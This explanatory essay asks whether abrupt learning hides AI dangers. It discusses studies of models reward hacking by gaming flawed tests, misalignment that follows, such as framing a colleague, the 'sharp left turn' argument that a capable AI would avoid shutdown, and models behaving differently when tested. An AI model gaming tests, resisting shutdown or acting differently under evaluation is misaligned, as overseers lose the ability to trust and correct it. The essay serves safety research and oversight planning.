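In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for hidden progress before hacking began. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on programming problems with flawed tests. At each checkpoint, they showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution might pass. Its answers to the three questions met a fixed standard at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of attempts at two checkpoints in a row, began at about step 164.

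A combined score, based on how often the model answered all three questions well for solutions that cheat, rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could predict. Among checkpoints where under 5% of attempts were hacks, those with a high score averaged a 37% hacking rate twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

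However, the score measures whether a model can recognise an exploit, not whether it will use one. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. Hacking fell from 40% of attempts to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The score barely changed, so using it to predict hacking under the complete tests would have given a false alarm. When they restored the flawed tests, hacking took 22 steps to reach 25%, compared with 164 the first time. A model's conduct can therefore improve suddenly while the model keeps the ability that made the bad conduct possible.

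### Misalignment after reward hacking

Reward hacking can also lead to broader misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack in the company's production coding environments later behaved badly in unrelated tests. The models had already learned about possible hacks, either from their instructions or from invented documents.

The link between hacking and misalignment depended on how the instructions described hacking. Telling the model that hacking was acceptable almost eliminated blatant misalignment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Permission doesn't make a model hack less, so the same conduct seems to generalise differently depending on whether it breaks a rule. This technique is called inoculation prompting. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite other experiments showing that it can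 hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it in situations that resemble the training.

A replication with public models found a less consistent link between reward hacking and misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to hack when their instructions described the hacks but told the models not to use them. In the worst of these runs, misalignment averaged only about 4% to 6% over several tests.

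When the models learned about hacks from documents instead, only the two Olmo models began hacking. Their average misalignment was between 5.7% and 12.8%, and most of the increase came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in random seed scored 65% and 39% on that test. In two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Reading about hacking, rather than doing it, may therefore cause some of the misalignment in such experiments.

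In Beigi and colleagues' results, the combined score rose about 45 steps before misalignment on unrelated questions and about 40 steps before sustained hacking, so the two kinds of bad conduct appeared at nearly the same time. Over all checkpoints, the score and misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.87, but this is weak evidence that one causes the other because both rose during training.

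## Whether abrupt learning makes dangers harder to anticipate

Reward hacking can take off after hundreds of training steps in which it barely occurs, and the alarm for emergent misalignment usually went off no earlier than the misalignment itself. Results like these support a common worry in AI safety, that a network could become dangerous before its developers notice any change. The argument has four premises:

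1. Some dangerous capabilities, or dispositions to behave badly, depend on rules that networks acquire abruptly.
2. The curve that developers monitor during training doesn't show the change coming.
3. Developers test too rarely to catch the change under way.
4. No other available signal gives usable warning.

If all four premises hold for some danger, developers will learn of it only after the network has the capability or disposition. All four are necessary, because one good warning signal would defeat the argument even if the change were sudden.

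### Where the argument comes from

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made much of this argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They observed that a language model's overall loss falls predictably as developers add weights, data and computation, but that nobody can predict which specific abilities the model will have. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

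One of their examples is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%. They warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way and "may be difficult to anticipate".

These jumps are between models of different sizes, and Ganguli and colleagues mention jumps during training only in a note on grokking. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, so accuracy could rise gradually between them. All-or-nothing marking also exaggerates the jump. If a model had to get three digits right independently, scores of 8% and 80% would correspond to 43% and 93% accuracy per digit.

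In a second argument from 2022, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that some AI system will start to perform well far outside the situations it trained in, and that its alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intended) will fail at the same time. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and argues that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because those lessons help with almost any aim, while nothing comparable pushes a system towards the particular aims its developers want. Soares also expects that once a system is capable enough, it will have a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever its aims, and that this will override any habit of accepting shutdown.

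Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, but did so by giving our ancestors hunger and a sex drive. Once humans could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

If Soares is right, good results before the turn are falsely reassuring. A developer might train a system to accept shutdown in video games and to answer moral questions correctly, then conclude that alignment is easy. But these results would show only how the system behaves while it is too weak for its aims to matter.

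This argument depends less on suddenness than the name "sharp left turn" suggests. Tests that measure only a weak system's habits would mislead developers even if the system grew stronger over several years. But a slow change would give them a chance to see some habits fail before others. Soares's prediction is also hard to test in advance. He says he could change his mind if he saw systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the levels.

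Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Soares had already heard one version of this objection, that humans pulled ahead by inventing culture and an AI system can't gain the same advantage over people who already have it. Others argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

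### Single rules and bundles of skills

Most of the clearest cases of abrupt learning involve one rule, such as copying whatever followed a word the last time it appeared or adding numbers by rotation. The capabilities that worry developers are much broader. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to design, check, formulate and disseminate a new agent.

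If a network learns the many skills involved in a task at different times, its average performance across them will rise smoothly, just as aggregate loss falls smoothly. But if the task needs every skill, performance on the task itself can jump as sharply as if it depended on a single rule. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and a network learns each one abruptly at a random point in training. The network fails the task until it has learned the tenth skill, then succeeds.

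Testing the skills separately would give plenty of notice in this example, because the ninth skill arrives, on average, about 9,100 steps (one eleventh of the run) before the tenth. A tester who tried only the complete task would get no notice. Breadth makes a danger easier to anticipate if people know what the parts are and can measure them one at a time. That isn't always possible. In parity puzzles, for example, a network that has found two of the three hidden bits still scores 50%.

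Human users also make the risk increase more gradually. A team that already has a good chemist doesn't need a model that is good at chemistry, so a model can become dangerous when used by some teams before it can do everything itself.

Bad conduct can be much closer to a single rule than expertise in weapons is. The rule "change the tests so that the program passes" works on a wide range of programming problems, and some models abruptly began using an exploit. Emergent misalignment also rose quickly, but with almost no plateau first. The premise that dangers depend on abruptly learned rules is therefore more plausible for particular bad habits than for weapons expertise. There is little evidence either way about goals, because the o3 test compared only a few checkpoints.

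### What the monitored curve shows

The claim that training curves give no warning is the best supported of the four claims. Aggregate loss barely moves when a network learns one rare skill, and loss stayed flat while the circuit for modular addition formed. Even for copying, which produces a visible bump in the loss, the best loss-based rule typically predicted the change only 50 steps ahead.

The problem can be worse in reinforcement learning, where developers watch the reward. When a model finds a loophole, its reward rises, so the reward curve looks like successful training.

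However, developers can also watch curves other than loss and reward. The trend in time horizons has been a fairly good guide to overall progress, although the same approach would have missed the jump on ARC-AGI-3. The premise therefore holds for loss and reward, but is too pessimistic about broad capabilities that people already measure.

### How often to test

Whether tests catch a change depends on how long it lasts and how far apart the tests are. Suppose a change takes w steps, tests come every T steps, and the timing of the change is unrelated to the schedule. The chance that at least one test falls during the change is

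P = w/T

or 100% if w is at least T. If a transition is 300 steps wide and tests are 5,000 steps apart, they catch it midway 6% of the time.

A warning usually lasts longer than the transition that follows. In Howe's main experiment on copying, the median warning lasted 975 steps. Tests 5,000 steps apart would see a warning of that length about 20% of the time. Closer spacing helps in two ways, because it makes the warning more likely to be seen and can leave more time to respond:

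| Steps between tests | Transition caught midway | Warning seen | Average notice left when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6% | 20% | 488 steps |
| 2,000 | 15% | 49% | 488 steps |
| 975 | 31% | 100% | 488 steps |
| 500 | 60% | 100% | 725 steps |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 825 steps |

A developer would need about five times as many tests as on the 5,000-step schedule to be sure of seeing the warning, and about 17 times as many to be sure of catching the transition itself. Testing this often is practical for an automatic measurement of one attention head, but not for a long evaluation by experts.

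Regular tests are more likely to catch a warning if warnings get longer in longer runs. Howe's alarm typically came 84% of the way to the jump. If that proportion held for a capability that appeared at step 100,000, the warning would last about 16,000 steps, and tests every 5,000 steps would fall within it at least three times. But Howe found the proportion in small networks whose jumps all came within a threefold range of times, so applying it to a frontier model is a guess.

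Abrupt learning also weakens safety margins. A developer might test a model every 5,000 steps and plan to act once it scores 30%, because a score of 60% would be dangerous. If the score climbs steadily from 0 to 100% over 50,000 steps, it takes 15,000 steps to go from 30% to 60%, which leaves time for three tests. If the climb takes 300 steps, the score goes from 30% to 60% in 90 steps, and the chance that a test falls within those steps is only 1.8%.

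If tests during training miss an abrupt transition, the next test will still detect the new capability, on average 2,500 steps after the transition ends if tests are 5,000 steps apart. That is soon enough for dangers that arise only after public release, as long as the developer tests the finished model and the test works. It may be too late if the model can cause harm during training, or if the company starts using it internally straight away. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined risks that can arise before public release, in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

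### Other sources of warning

Some signals can give useful warning, as Howe's forecasts of copying showed. In the earlier work on grokking, one forecast gave 18,000 steps' notice on new runs, more than the 5,200 Howe had set as the standard for success.

These successes don't yet extend to the dangers people worry about. The copying forecasts relied on a known precursor, and the best grokking forecasts lost most of their advance warning when Howe altered the training. That is a serious weakness for a company that changes its training methods from one model to the next. Researchers also couldn't use the score that rose before sustained reward hacking to tell whether a model would go on to cheat.

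Internal signals would be especially valuable when a model's behaviour is misleading. Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety methods based on behaviour aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Testing the same behaviour more often wouldn't solve that problem.

The cases support the argument for a narrower class of dangers than Ganguli and colleagues or Soares describe. The argument is most convincing when the danger comes from one rule, nobody has identified a precursor, and harm could occur before the next test. It is weaker for a broad capability whose parts people can test separately, even if the network learns every part abruptly.

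### Gradual changes that go unseen

Gradual learning can also surprise developers if they never test for an ability or if their tests fail to draw it out. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts almost any input, so whole areas of competence can remain unknown until someone happens to ask the right question. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which gave them access to close to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

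How testers run a model also affects which abilities they find. A developer who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's first, low score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would have badly underestimated the model, whether it had learned the relevant skills abruptly or gradually.

Even a slow change in AI research can be well advanced before anyone notices it, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic, for example, has been trying to judge how much its own models speed up the development of new ones, an effect that builds up over several generations of models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's prospectus for investors. The version from 26 October warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, the company added that this had happened in the past.

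Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Frequent testing helps with sudden changes during training, but it does little about models that behave differently when tested.

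Abrupt learning makes dangers harder to anticipate in one way, because it removes the intermediate results that would otherwise show a capability developing. But even when learning is gradual, those results exist only if someone is running a test that can detect the capability. Where no such test exists, developing one is likely to help more than running existing tests more often.

### Testing in practice in 2026

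Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July, requires a Risk Report, its broadest risk assessment, every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

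Three to six months is a long time at the current pace. At Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. The company also publishes system cards with new models, which describe the models' abilities and safety tests and provide another check besides the Risk Reports.

The policy doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will be used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail". It also doesn't set a safety margin for automated research, though it says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible". This flexibility is useful when tests go out of date quickly, but it also means there is no agreed score that must trigger a warning. Howe's forecasts, by contrast, were convincing largely because the rule was fixed before the runs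 began.

Outside evaluators usually work on one model at a time. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Nobody could repeat a process like this every few thousand training steps.

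There is a reasonable case for relying on such assessments. They cover many abilities, so they should detect a broad capability as its parts improve, and a test of a finished model doesn't have to catch a transition while it is happening. Outside reviewers have also agreed with some of the resulting judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low.

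Part of the case against is that models are approaching the maximum score on the tests, which then can't show further improvement, whether gradual or sudden. By February 2026, this had happened with most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and the company's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence didn't adequately support that conclusion. In August, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company's best task-based research tests had also reached their limit.

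Much of the evidence also comes from the developer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the August report concedes several weaknesses in its reasoning without changing its conclusions.

In the August report, Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. That experience is useful if propensities change slowly from one model to the next, but much less useful if they can change suddenly with scale.

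Mowshowitz raised a similar concern about biology in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). He agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. These views are compatible because a test can be accurate for the model being tested and still be a poor guide to the next one, especially if it measures a complete task that the current model can't yet do.

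### Thresholds based on expected progress

A developer can avoid relying on a well-timed test by acting on what it expects. Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows this. One way to meet the threshold is with models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase.

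Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives the example of a company whose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. The baseline is the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, so a single unusually good model doesn't count.

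On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card was about a single model and the later statement was about where the research is heading.

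The dispute over earlier models shows why waiting for observed progress can be a problem. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. Even experts with access to unpublished data couldn't say with confidence whether the company had already crossed it almost four months earlier.

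A threshold based on expectations can trigger precautions before a change is complete, but it depends on an accurate forecast. Extrapolation works better for an overall rate of progress than for a particular ability that a model may acquire in one jump. Outsiders also have little way to check the forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, so outsiders have no specific prediction to check later.
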